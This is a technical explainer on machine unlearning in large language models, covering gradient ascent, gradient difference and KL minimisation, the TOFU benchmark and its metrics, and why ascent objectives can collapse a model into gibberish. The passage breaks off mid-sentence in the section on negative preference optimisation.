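# Unlearning by gradient difference and KL minimisation: telling erased knowledge from a broken model

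## What unlearning tries to do, and two ways a forget score can reach zero

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen part of what it learned. For a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that part might be one person's private details, the lyrics of a song or instructions for making a weapon. The usual check is to ask the model questions about the material and count the right answers. A score near zero can mean that the model has lost the chosen knowledge, or that it has lost nearly everything and can no longer write a sentence. Gradient difference and KL minimisation, two standard baseline methods, sometimes do that much damage.

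### Why people want models to forget

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the EU's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions that include free expression and legal claims. The article doesn't mention models already trained on that data. The same gap arises in India, where the Delhi High Court held on 29 May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. Experts interviewed for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) pointed out that deleting a record does not remove what a model has learned from it.

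Copyright is a second motive for unlearning. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised song lyrics by nine German authors, and that the memorised text in the models' parameters was an unauthorised copy. OpenAI has appealed. It maintains that models learn statistical relationships and hold no retrievable copies of their training data, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports. If the ruling survives the appeal, a filter that blocks lyrics in the output may not be enough, since the copy would still be in the model.

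The third motive is safety. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), researchers now also try to remove knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. These efforts don't start with a request about particular documents, and nobody can list every text that taught the model the subject.

When the documents are known, the clean remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this takes an enormous amount of computation, possibly for every request. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that with current language models, even revisiting a small fraction of the remaining data takes too much computation. Practical methods therefore adjust the finished model.

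### Loss, divergence and three objectives

The *forget set* contains the examples that the model should unlearn. The *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep, often close in subject to the forget set. The *retrained reference* is a model that went through the same training without the forget set, so it shows how a model behaves when it has never learned that material. Researchers can build one when the training run is small enough to repeat.

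A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

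Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, set out the three methods in a form that many later papers follow. Take an example $x$ made of a question $q$ and an answer $a$. Its loss is the average over the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(x,w) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} -\log P_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $w$ are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The answer has $|a|$ tokens, $a_i$ is the $i$-th token, $a_{<i}$ are the answer tokens before it, and $P_w$ is the probability the model assigns. Averaging $\ell$ over all the examples in a set $S$ gives $L(S,w)$. Ordinary training makes this average small.

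Gradient ascent (GA) does the reverse on the forget set $S_F$. It minimises minus the forget loss, which is the same as pushing the loss up:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = -L(S_F, w)$$

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set $S_R$:

$$L_{\mathrm{GradDiff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

Each update now pushes the model towards wrong answers on the forget set and right answers on the retain set. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the forget set rather than the retain set.

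KL minimisation (KL Min) needs one more quantity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree exactly and positive otherwise. If the original model gave two candidate tokens 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. KL Min turns this into a penalty on retain text. For a single retain example $s$, the penalty is

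$$D(s,w) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t=2}^{|s|}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{w_0}(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\,\|\,P_w(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\big)$$

The full objective averages that penalty over the retain set and keeps the ascent term:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{s \in S_R} D(s,w) \;-\; L(S_F, w)$$

$|S_R|$ is the number of retain examples, $|s|$ is the length of $s$ in tokens, and $s_{<t}$ is its text before position $t$. The weights before unlearning are $w_0$ and the current weights are $w$. $P_{w_0}(\cdot \mid s_{<t})$ and $P_w(\cdot \mid s_{<t})$ are the old and new probabilities for every possible next token. GradDiff trains the model towards the correct retain answers, while KL Min trains it towards the original model's predictions on the same text, including its mistakes.

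KL minimisation penalises divergence from the original model only on the retain set, though its name can suggest that it keeps the model close to the original everywhere. On forget-set text the ascent term acts alone, and because the loss has no upper limit, that term always pushes the model further from the original. Any protection for the model's other abilities has to carry over from the retain examples. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) raises a related problem with GradDiff, citing earlier studies in which the method still altered models heavily and distorted their ordinary responses.

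Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, express most such methods as one weighted sum of a removal loss, a loss on retained data and a penalty for moving away from the original model. GA uses only the first term, GradDiff the first two, and KL Min the first and third. The formulas above set every weight to one, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that choice.

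### An invented example with four models

Suppose a company asks each of four models 100 questions about the unwanted material and 100 about material it wants to keep. The models answer in short free text. Someone marks each answer right or wrong, and separately marks it readable or unreadable. All the numbers here are invented.

| Invented model | Forget questions right | Retain questions right | Readable answers |
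|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 100% |
| Retrained reference | 12 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 100% |
| Selectively changed | 14 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 98% |
| Broken | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 3% |

On forget accuracy alone, the broken model ranks first. The retrained reference, which was never trained on the material, ranks second, and the selectively changed model, which is roughly what the company wanted, ranks third. This order makes no sense given the other two columns. The selectively changed model is within three points of the reference on both sets of questions, while the broken model is 90 points below the reference on the retain set.

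The readability column shows whether a model with three right answers out of 100 is fluent but lacks the knowledge, or is producing gibberish. Retain accuracy can't distinguish the two. Maini and colleagues give a real example of gibberish. After two epochs of KL Min (an epoch is one pass through the forget set), their model answered a question about the next career step of Raven Marais, an invented author, with a sentence that began normally and trailed off into "running running running".

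A good retain score by itself is also weak evidence that unlearning worked, since the original model, in the first row of the table, has the best one. *REDaCT* (2026), a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, reports that GA, GradDiff and KL Min kept utility scores between 0.702 and 0.770, compared with 0.787 before unlearning, largely because they had failed to remove the forget-set knowledge.

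### Why zero can be too low

The reference in the invented table gets 12 forget questions right without having been trained on the answers. Real references also score above zero on forget questions, often well above.

Multiple-choice tests are the simplest case. Random guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and the chance of getting none right over 100 questions is about one in three trillion. A score of zero would mean either that the model systematically picks wrong options, which requires some remaining knowledge of the right ones, or that it produces nothing the scorer can read as a choice.

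Scores for free-text answers also have a floor, though it is less obvious. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. Maini and colleagues use the recall version, which is the share of the correct answer's words that are in that sequence. Before training on their invented authors, the model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. After training, they scored 0.98 and 0.87.

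Much of that floor probably comes from wording that right and wrong answers share. One correct answer in the benchmark is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The same sentence ending in "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8 with the fact wrong. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) cites this as a reason to distrust ROUGE-L as a measure of forgetting, and adds that correct answers worded differently can score low. To bring the score down to zero, unlearning has to destroy the shared wording as well as the fact.

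The same is true of image classifiers, where wording is not a complication. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) picked 5,000 of 40,000 training pictures at random as the forget set and trained a reference model on the remaining 35,000. It labelled 86.32% of the forget set correctly, close to its 85.91% on ordinary test pictures, because it had not trained on either set. A model that scores well below that level has, in their terms, over-forgotten, and the shortfall could reveal which pictures were removed.

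A forget score of zero is the right target in some settings. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) removes whole classes from image classifiers. A model retrained without those classes also scores zero on them, because it has no examples to learn their labels from.

Triantafillou and colleagues explain the difference with a *memorisation score*, which is the probability that a model gets an example right after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the example contributed only 0.05, so removing its influence should barely change the answer.

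### Two definitions of success

People disagree about the goal of unlearning, which causes much of the confusion over a forget score of zero. Some define success as matching the retrained reference model, others as no longer producing the answer.

Yoon, Jun and No argued in *Position* (June 2026) that only the first should be called unlearning. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Their definition therefore requires the spread of models that an unlearning procedure produces to be within a set tolerance of the spread that retraining without the forget set produces. Researchers may choose how to measure the distance between the two spreads, but the baseline is always training without the forget set. Refusing to answer, making a phrase less likely or overwriting a fact can all be useful, but Yoon, Jun and No want researchers to call these suppression,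 editing or alignment.

Their most persuasive case is a model that trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to maths problems, and someone then demands that it unlearn them. If the test only checks whether the model still answers those same problems, it can pass by refusing, even though it keeps the skill it gained from the solutions and can use it on new problems. A model that matched the retrained reference would also lose the skill, to the extent that the reference lacks it.

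The second definition is built into many scoring schemes. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports each method's distance from an ideal point with a retain score of 1 and a forget score of 0, both measured by word overlap. Under the same formula, the accuracies in the invented table put the broken model 0.97 from the ideal and the reference about 0.14, so the broken model scores badly, as it should. But a model that refused every forget question and otherwise equalled the reference would be only 0.07 from the ideal, closer than the reference itself, which never saw the data.

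Yoon and colleagues consider several objections. One is that in many products the only risk is that the model will output the material, so it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree where controlling outputs is the only aim, but reply that the material may remain inside the model and come back under rephrased questions or a little further training. Another objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check. They recommend stating a substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the disputed data was added, or claiming less. That seems right as a rule for reporting results, though it leaves the owner of a very large model with no direct way to show that unlearning worked.

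Yu and colleagues trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, then ran identical unlearning on each. The models diverged, and their loss of accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders. A method that uses only the forget set, with no information about the training order, can't bring all these models to the same reference. This argument covers GA but not methods that also use retain data, such as GradDiff and KL Min.

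Researchers disagree about which goal should be called "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues call matching the retrained reference "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Their reference for unlearning is a model that trained on no examples of the concept. This is the more natural target for weapons knowledge, and such a model might well score no better than chance on a multiple-choice test.

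Whether nonsense output counts as success also depends on the definition of unlearning. If the only requirement is that the answer never appears, a string of repeated words in reply to a forget-set question is as good as a refusal, provided the model works normally elsewhere. If the model must behave like one retrained without the forget set, the same reply is a failure, because the retrained model would give a fluent answer that is usually wrong but occasionally right.

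## The fictitious-authors benchmark and its three ascent methods

Maini and colleagues designed their benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), so that retraining a reference model would take little compute. Its forget sets contain biographies of fictitious people, so a model can only have learned the facts from the benchmark's training data. In January 2024 they used it to compare gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation under the same conditions, and later papers have rerun the comparison on newer models.

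### Two hundred invented authors

GPT-4 wrote the biographies as 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 authors, 4,000 pairs in all. The prompt specified details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs. An earlier, looser prompt had produced authors who were mostly born in the 1970s, with book titles full of words like "echoes" and "shadows". Another language model might produce the same patterns and get some answers right without having seen them, so the final prompt used words from the titles of real books.

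The team trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 question-answer pairs for five epochs. The reference models were trained the same way, but without the forget set. The three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors (40, 200 and 400 questions), or 1%, 5% and 10% of the data.

Unlearning also ran for five epochs, with 32 questions per weight update. The model gets about 6 updates on the smallest forget set, 31 on the middle one and 62 on the largest. When a method does more damage at 10% than at 1%, the extra updates may contribute as much as the extra authors.

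The test questions cover the forget set, the retain set, real authors and general facts about the world. The last two show how far damage spreads beyond the invented authors.

### Turning answers into scores

The first score is answer probability. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so the benchmark corrects for length:

$$p(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|} = e^{-\ell}$$

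Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token. For real authors and world facts, the score is the right answer's share of the total probability assigned to several fixed options.

The second score is ROUGE-L recall, the word-overlap measure with the high floor. It scores the text the model writes, whereas answer probability measures how likely the model is to produce a given text.

The truth ratio compares a true answer with false ones. Training raised the probability of one exact wording, so the benchmark uses a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer and five false answers $\hat a$ in the same style:

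$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the paraphrase and 0.3 on average to the false answers, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is low for a model that has learned the fact and near 1 for a model that assigns similar probabilities to both. *GROM* (2026) notes that newer evaluation code averages the smaller of $R_{\text{truth}}$ and $1/R_{\text{truth}}$ over the forget set, so assigning much higher probability to the false answers also lowers the score.

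Model utility combines nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and a truth-ratio score, $\max(0, 1-R_{\text{truth}})$, each on the retain set, real authors and world facts. The benchmark takes their harmonic mean:

$$U = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/m_i}$$

One very low value makes the whole score low. Eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

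Forget quality, the last score, tests whether the unlearned model and the retrained reference have the same distribution of truth ratios on the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of questions with a ratio of at most $x$ in each model, and finds the largest gap $D$ between the two shares over all values of $x$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios, which the benchmark counts as good forgetting.

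For a forget set of $n$ questions, the p-value is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$, an approximation that *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also gives. A gap of $D = 0.3$ produces a p-value of about 0.055 with 40 questions and about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ with 400. The same gap therefore passes on the 1% forget set and fails by a wide margin on the 10% set, so comparing forget quality between sizes makes little sense.

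### Results at 1%, 5% and 10%

On the 1% forget set, utility barely changed, but no method reached a p-value of 0.05. The values stayed below 0.01 for Llama and 0.001 for Phi, and running Phi for ten epochs instead of five didn't help. On the larger sets, utility fell steeply. Some models wrote gibberish on all four kinds of question after only two epochs, and the "running running running" answer comes from one of these runs.

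Maini and colleagues published these results mainly as graphs. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) repeated the comparison, again for five epochs, and reported the numbers. It chose each method's learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, from three candidates. The table shows its results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the original model and the reference measured on the 10% split.

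| Model | Forget probability | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.000 |
| Retrained reference | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.000 |
| GA, 1% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| GradDiff, 1% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.014 |
| KL Min, 1% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| GA, 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.012 |
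| GradDiff, 5% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.000 |
| KL Min, 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.016 |
| GA, 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| GradDiff, 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| KL Min, 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.181 |

At 1%, all three methods look fairly good on the first four columns and fail only on forget quality. The reference for that split has a forget probability of 0.18 and a forget ROUGE of 0.38, and the unlearned models score fairly close to those values.

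With the 5% forget set, GA and KL Min destroyed the model. ROUGE fell to zero on real authors and world facts as well, so the KL penalty on retain text did not visibly protect the model. GradDiff did more selective damage. Its ROUGE was 0.21 on the retain set, 0.61 on real authors and 0.87 on world facts, compared with 0.89 on world facts before unlearning. The original graphs for GradDiff show the same order, with the heaviest losses on the questions most like the forget set.

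GradDiff did better at 10% than at 5%. In the original graphs, its utility dropped sharply and then recovered as training continued, probably because the retain term was catching up with the ascent term. The 10% run may have done better because it has twice as many updates in which to recover. Its utility of 0.58 still understates the damage. Retain ROUGE halved, from 0.98 to 0.49, but some scores on real authors rose, and the harmonic mean hid much of the loss.

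Phi-1.5 broke down later. At 5%, utility was 0.29 for GA, 0.48 for GradDiff and 0.36 for KL Min, compared with 0.55 before unlearning. At 10%, it was zero for GA and KL Min and 0.35 for GradDiff. A model with zero utility can still have some abilities left. After KL Min at 10%, Phi had a ROUGE of 0.41 on world facts, about half its original score. Its utility was zero because utility is a harmonic mean, which falls to about zero when any component does, and its answer probability on the retain set was zero to four decimal places.

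### A broken model can pass the statistical test

A collapsed model gets perfect scores on forget probability and forget ROUGE and a very low score on utility. Forget quality is erratic for collapsed models. The model in the table's last row can't answer questions about anything, yet it passes with a p-value of 0.18, well above the threshold. The same method scored 0.42 with Phi. GA at 10% on Llama produced an equally broken model, but it failed with a p-value of 0.0000.

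The truth ratio causes this because it divides the probability of the false answers by that of the paraphrase, so it doesn't show how large either one is. Suppose the reference model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.10 and the false answers 0.07. The ratio is 0.7. A collapsed model that gives them 0.0000010 and 0.0000007 has the same ratio, although it would almost never write either answer. A collapsed model's ratios seem to depend partly on luck. On Llama at 10%, the average ratio was 0.68 for the reference model, 0.69 after KL Min and 0.89 after GA.

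Maini and colleagues warned that a model writing random words might match the reference's truth ratios and get a high forget quality. But when they tested a model with random weights, its forget quality was low, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the 10% set. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also reports low forget quality for broken models. It applied KL Min to Phi-1.5 through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. On the 5% and 10% sets, utility was zero and forget quality was about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, respectively.

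A model that has never seen the material can also fail the test. Before any training on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.165 against the 1% reference, 0.030 against the 5% one and 0.003 against the 10% one, and the last two scores are below 0.05. This is probably because the references had learned the style of the biographies from the retain set. Forget quality therefore measures similarity to one particular reference, and a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the model retains any of the material.

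The benchmark's remedy is to read forget quality together with utility. This shows that KL Min at 10% is broken, since its utility is zero, but it helps less with a model that works normally and still retains the knowledge it was meant to lose.

### Changing the reference answers

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) showed how much forget quality depends on which answers go into the truth ratio. They ran GA on the 1% forget set with Llama-3.1-8B and reported the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, where zero is the best score. Unlearning improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. The model could still reproduce those answers word for word, including one stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

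This is a fair objection to reading a better score as progress. The model still fails the test, because the threshold of 0.05 corresponds to −1.3 on this scale. The exact values are also puzzling. With 40 questions per model, the smallest possible p-value is about $10^{-23}$, or −23 on this scale, so a score of −31.05 can't come from a plain comparison of that size, and the direction of the change is more reliable than the amount.

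Their replacement, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), uses no fixed answers. For each question $q$, both the retrained reference and the unlearned model generate 100 answers by plain random sampling. Each model then scores its own answers and the other model's:

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_r}\!\left[\log\frac{P_r(x \mid q)}{P_u(x \mid q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_u}\!\left[\log\frac{P_u(x \mid q)}{P_r(x \mid q)}\right]$$

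$P_r$ is the reference, $P_u$ is the unlearned model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled answers $x$. The first term grows when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the reference's answers, and the second grows when the reference assigns low probability to the unlearned model's answers. The two terms are the Kullback–Leibler divergence taken in both directions. A distance of zero means that the two models behave alike. Since two references trained with different random seeds also differ a little, the distance between them is the realistic target.

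One forget-set question is about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, who is a civil engineer. The reference model lacks this information, so its answers are guesses. "An accountant" is among its ten most likely answers, with a negative log probability of 4.1 (about a 1.7% chance). For two other reference models, trained with different seeds, the values for the same answer were 4.2 and 6.8. The value was 1,608 for the model after GA and 1,320 for the model after GradDiff. In 100 attempts at the question, the GA model produced only "narratives narratives narratives", and the GradDiff model alternated between that and "and and and".

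None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested came near the target. With GA and GradDiff, FADE rose during unlearning, which means the models moved further from the reference than they were before unlearning began. Cho and colleagues did not test KL Min.

A collapsed model can't pass FADE by luck the way it can pass forget quality. But a high value doesn't show what went wrong, because models that remember everything, write gibberish or decline to answer are all far from the reference. Whether declining should count against a model depends on the definition of success. FADE also needs the retrained reference, which rules it out for the largest models.

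### The same methods on newer models

In September 2026, Yu, Duan and colleagues reran GA and GradDiff on five newer models and all three forget sets for their paper *Cascade*. They didn't test KL Min. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Forget set | Utility before | Reference's forget probability | GA: forget probability | GA: utility | GradDiff: forget probability | GradDiff: utility |
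|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10% | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

On Gemma at 1%, GradDiff clearly failed to forget. Forget probability stayed at 0.70 and forget ROUGE at 0.77, compared with 0.10 and 0.37 for the reference. Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete when given the beginning, was 0.71 for GradDiff and 0.11 for the reference. Utility was intact because the model had barely changed.

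Collapse was rare in this study. GA reduced utility to zero in only one of 15 combinations of model and forget set, Gemma at 10%, and GradDiff never did. On the two Qwen models, GradDiff left forget probability above 0.87 at every forget-set size. On the Llama models at 10%, it lowered forget probability to about half the reference's level and reduced utility by between a fifth and a third. The formulas are nearly the same as in 2024, so collapse depends heavily on the model and the training settings, especially the learning rate.

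The sample answers show that damage can also be patchy. After GA, a model answered all five questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa with repetitive gibberish. After GradDiff, a model gave her father's profession as "an engineer", which is half right, and invented a book title. When asked how her identity had influenced her work, it produced garbled fragments in several languages.

Yu and colleagues also proposed a single forgetting index, the harmonic mean of the truth ratio, one minus forget probability and one minus forget ROUGE. The collapsed Gemma model scores 0 on this index. Its truth ratio must have been close to zero, because the other two components are both at their maximum of 1. KL Min on Llama-2 had left the truth ratio near the reference's level, so the index would have scored that earlier collapse highly.

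It also rewards models for going below the reference. Their own method, also called Cascade, mostly answers forget-set questions with phrases like "I'm not sure I can help with that." On Llama-3.2-3B at 10%, its forget ROUGE is 0.02 and its index is 0.72, higher than the reference's 0.69. On Gemma at 10%, its forget ROUGE is 0.01, but the model can still complete most of an answer when given the start. Its extraction strength there is 0.74, compared with 0.93 before unlearning and 0.11 for the reference.

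## Why maximising the forget loss breaks a model

The end-of-run scores on TOFU show that ascent methods can break a model, but not how. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured the same methods throughout training. They found that GA briefly improves forgetting and then breaks the model. They traced the collapse to the loss, which keeps lowering a token's probability long after the model has stopped producing it.

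### The course of a collapse

Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and the benchmark's usual learning rate, but ran unlearning for ten epochs instead of five and averaged each curve over five random seeds. Under GA on the 5% forget set, utility soon fell to zero, and forget quality rose briefly before dropping. Over the same updates, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on general-knowledge questions grew rapidly, and the answers turned to gibberish.

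On the 1% set, GA and GradDiff reached their best forget quality at the sixth weight update and then got drastically worse. The benchmark's standard five epochs come to about six updates on that set, so the damage at 1% may be mild partly because training happened to stop near the peak. On the 5% and 10% sets, forget quality peaked below the passing mark of 0.05 before falling to tiny values.

Stopping training early can help, but the right time to stop varied from task to task, and Zhang and colleagues could see no pattern. Using forget quality to find that time also requires a retrained reference model.

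Collapse can also happen outside language models. In a second experiment, the team trained a two-class classifier with 128 adjustable weights, then had it unlearn 200 of its 1,200 examples. Within 1,200 steps, GA and GradDiff brought its predictions on the forget examples very close to those of the retrained reference, but its predictions on the retain examples kept moving further away.

### A push that never fades

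For each token $v$ in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Let $y$ be the token that actually comes next in the training text and $p$ its probability, so the loss is $-\log p$. The derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_v} = P(v) \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

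Ordinary training lowers the loss by raising the correct token's logit. The gradient on that logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p is the probability the model assigns to the token. The magnitude is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so the updates shrink as the model learns the token, and training settles.

Gradient ascent reverses the signs and pushes the same logit down with a gradient of size $1-p$. This is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, and almost 1 when $p$ is one in a million. The push is therefore weakest on tokens the model predicts with near certainty and strongest on tokens it has already forgotten, so the loss gives training no stopping point.

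A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4. To exceed that, a model has to give the correct token less than an even share, which means concentrating its probability on wrong tokens. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GA on a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had already been unlearned with another method. Within about ten updates, its loss on the *retain* set reached the hundreds, far worse than the 11.8 it would get by spreading probability evenly over its vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens.

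The forces act on logits, but training changes weights, which all contexts share. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect in a simple feed-forward network under GA. If the forget loss grows without limit, so do the logits. The final layer's weights must then also grow without limit if its inputs stay bounded. If its inputs don't stay bounded, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps.

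The proof doesn't cover a whole language model or a method with a retain term. But Garg and colleagues also saw excessive weight growth when they applied GradDiff to language models, mostly in the feed-forward layers rather than the attention layers. Their remedy keeps the ascent loss but trains only a small set of added weights, and passes those through a bounded function such as a sine so they can't grow past a fixed size.

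### Why a retain term may not be enough

The ascent term $-L(S_F,w)$ in GradDiff and KL Min has no lower bound, while the retain loss and the KL penalty can't fall below zero. A large enough rise in forget loss can therefore outweigh any given increase in the retain loss or KL penalty.

Suppose that during a GradDiff run the forget loss rises from 2 to 40 and the retain loss from 0.5 to 8. The objective, which training minimises, falls from $-2 + 0.5 = -1.5$ to $-40 + 8 = -32$. This counts as a large improvement, even though the typical probability of a correct retain token has dropped from about 0.61 to 0.0003. Most of the extra forget loss was also useless, because at a loss of 10 the model already gives the forget token a probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

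The objective would be even lower if the retain loss had stayed at 0.5, so the formula allows collapse but doesn't require it. Whether the model collapses depends on how strongly each term pushes during training. The retain loss in GradDiff pulls each correct token up with strength $1-p$, which is small when the model already knows the retain set. A retain token with probability 0.95 is pulled up with strength 0.05, while a forget token with probability 0.01 is pushed down with strength 0.99.

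KL Min starts with no protection at all. The derivative of its penalty with respect to a logit is the difference between the new and old probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{w_0}\,\|\,P_w)}{\partial z_v} = P_w(v) - P_{w_0}(v)$$

At the first update, the model being trained is identical to the original, so the KL term is exactly zero. In both gradient difference and KL minimisation, the term meant to protect retained knowledge has a strong effect only after the damage has begun. This fits the GradDiff runs on TOFU in which utility dropped sharply and later partly recovered.

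The retain term sometimes prevents collapse. Yin and colleagues found that GradDiff on the 10% forget set did not collapse Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the smaller one had a utility of 0.47. At 8 billion parameters, utility collapsed. They link the protection in the smaller models to overlap between the forget and retain sets. About 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so lowering the probability of forget tokens tends to raise the retain loss as well. They assume this effect for GradDiff rather than derive it. If they are right, a retain set with little in common with the forget set would protect the model less.

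A retain set also protects only what resembles it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with KL Min. The forget set covered Isaac Newton, the retain set covered Aristotle, and neither mentioned the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The researchers asked the model when and where each of the three was born.

After one epoch, the model correctly answered questions about Newton, Aristotle and Hinton. After five, it declined to answer about Newton, as intended, and still answered correctly about Aristotle, but it could no longer answer correctly about Hinton. After ten, all three answers ended in "Christmas Christmas Christmas". Newton was born on Christmas Day, so the repeated word came from the answer the model was supposed to forget. The answer about Aristotle still began with the correct year, 384 BCE, before it broke down.

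More data didn't fix the problem. Ji and colleagues added paraphrased forget answers to the forget set and false versions of the answers to the retain set, and KL Min's utility on the 10% TOFU split fell from 0.05 to zero.

### A weight that fades

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats every forget answer as one:

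$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the current model's probability for a whole forget answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the answer's probability under the original model, before unlearning. The subscript does not refer to the retrained reference. The setting $\beta$ is positive. As $p$ approaches zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero.

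The gradient of this loss is the GA gradient with each example multiplied by a weight:

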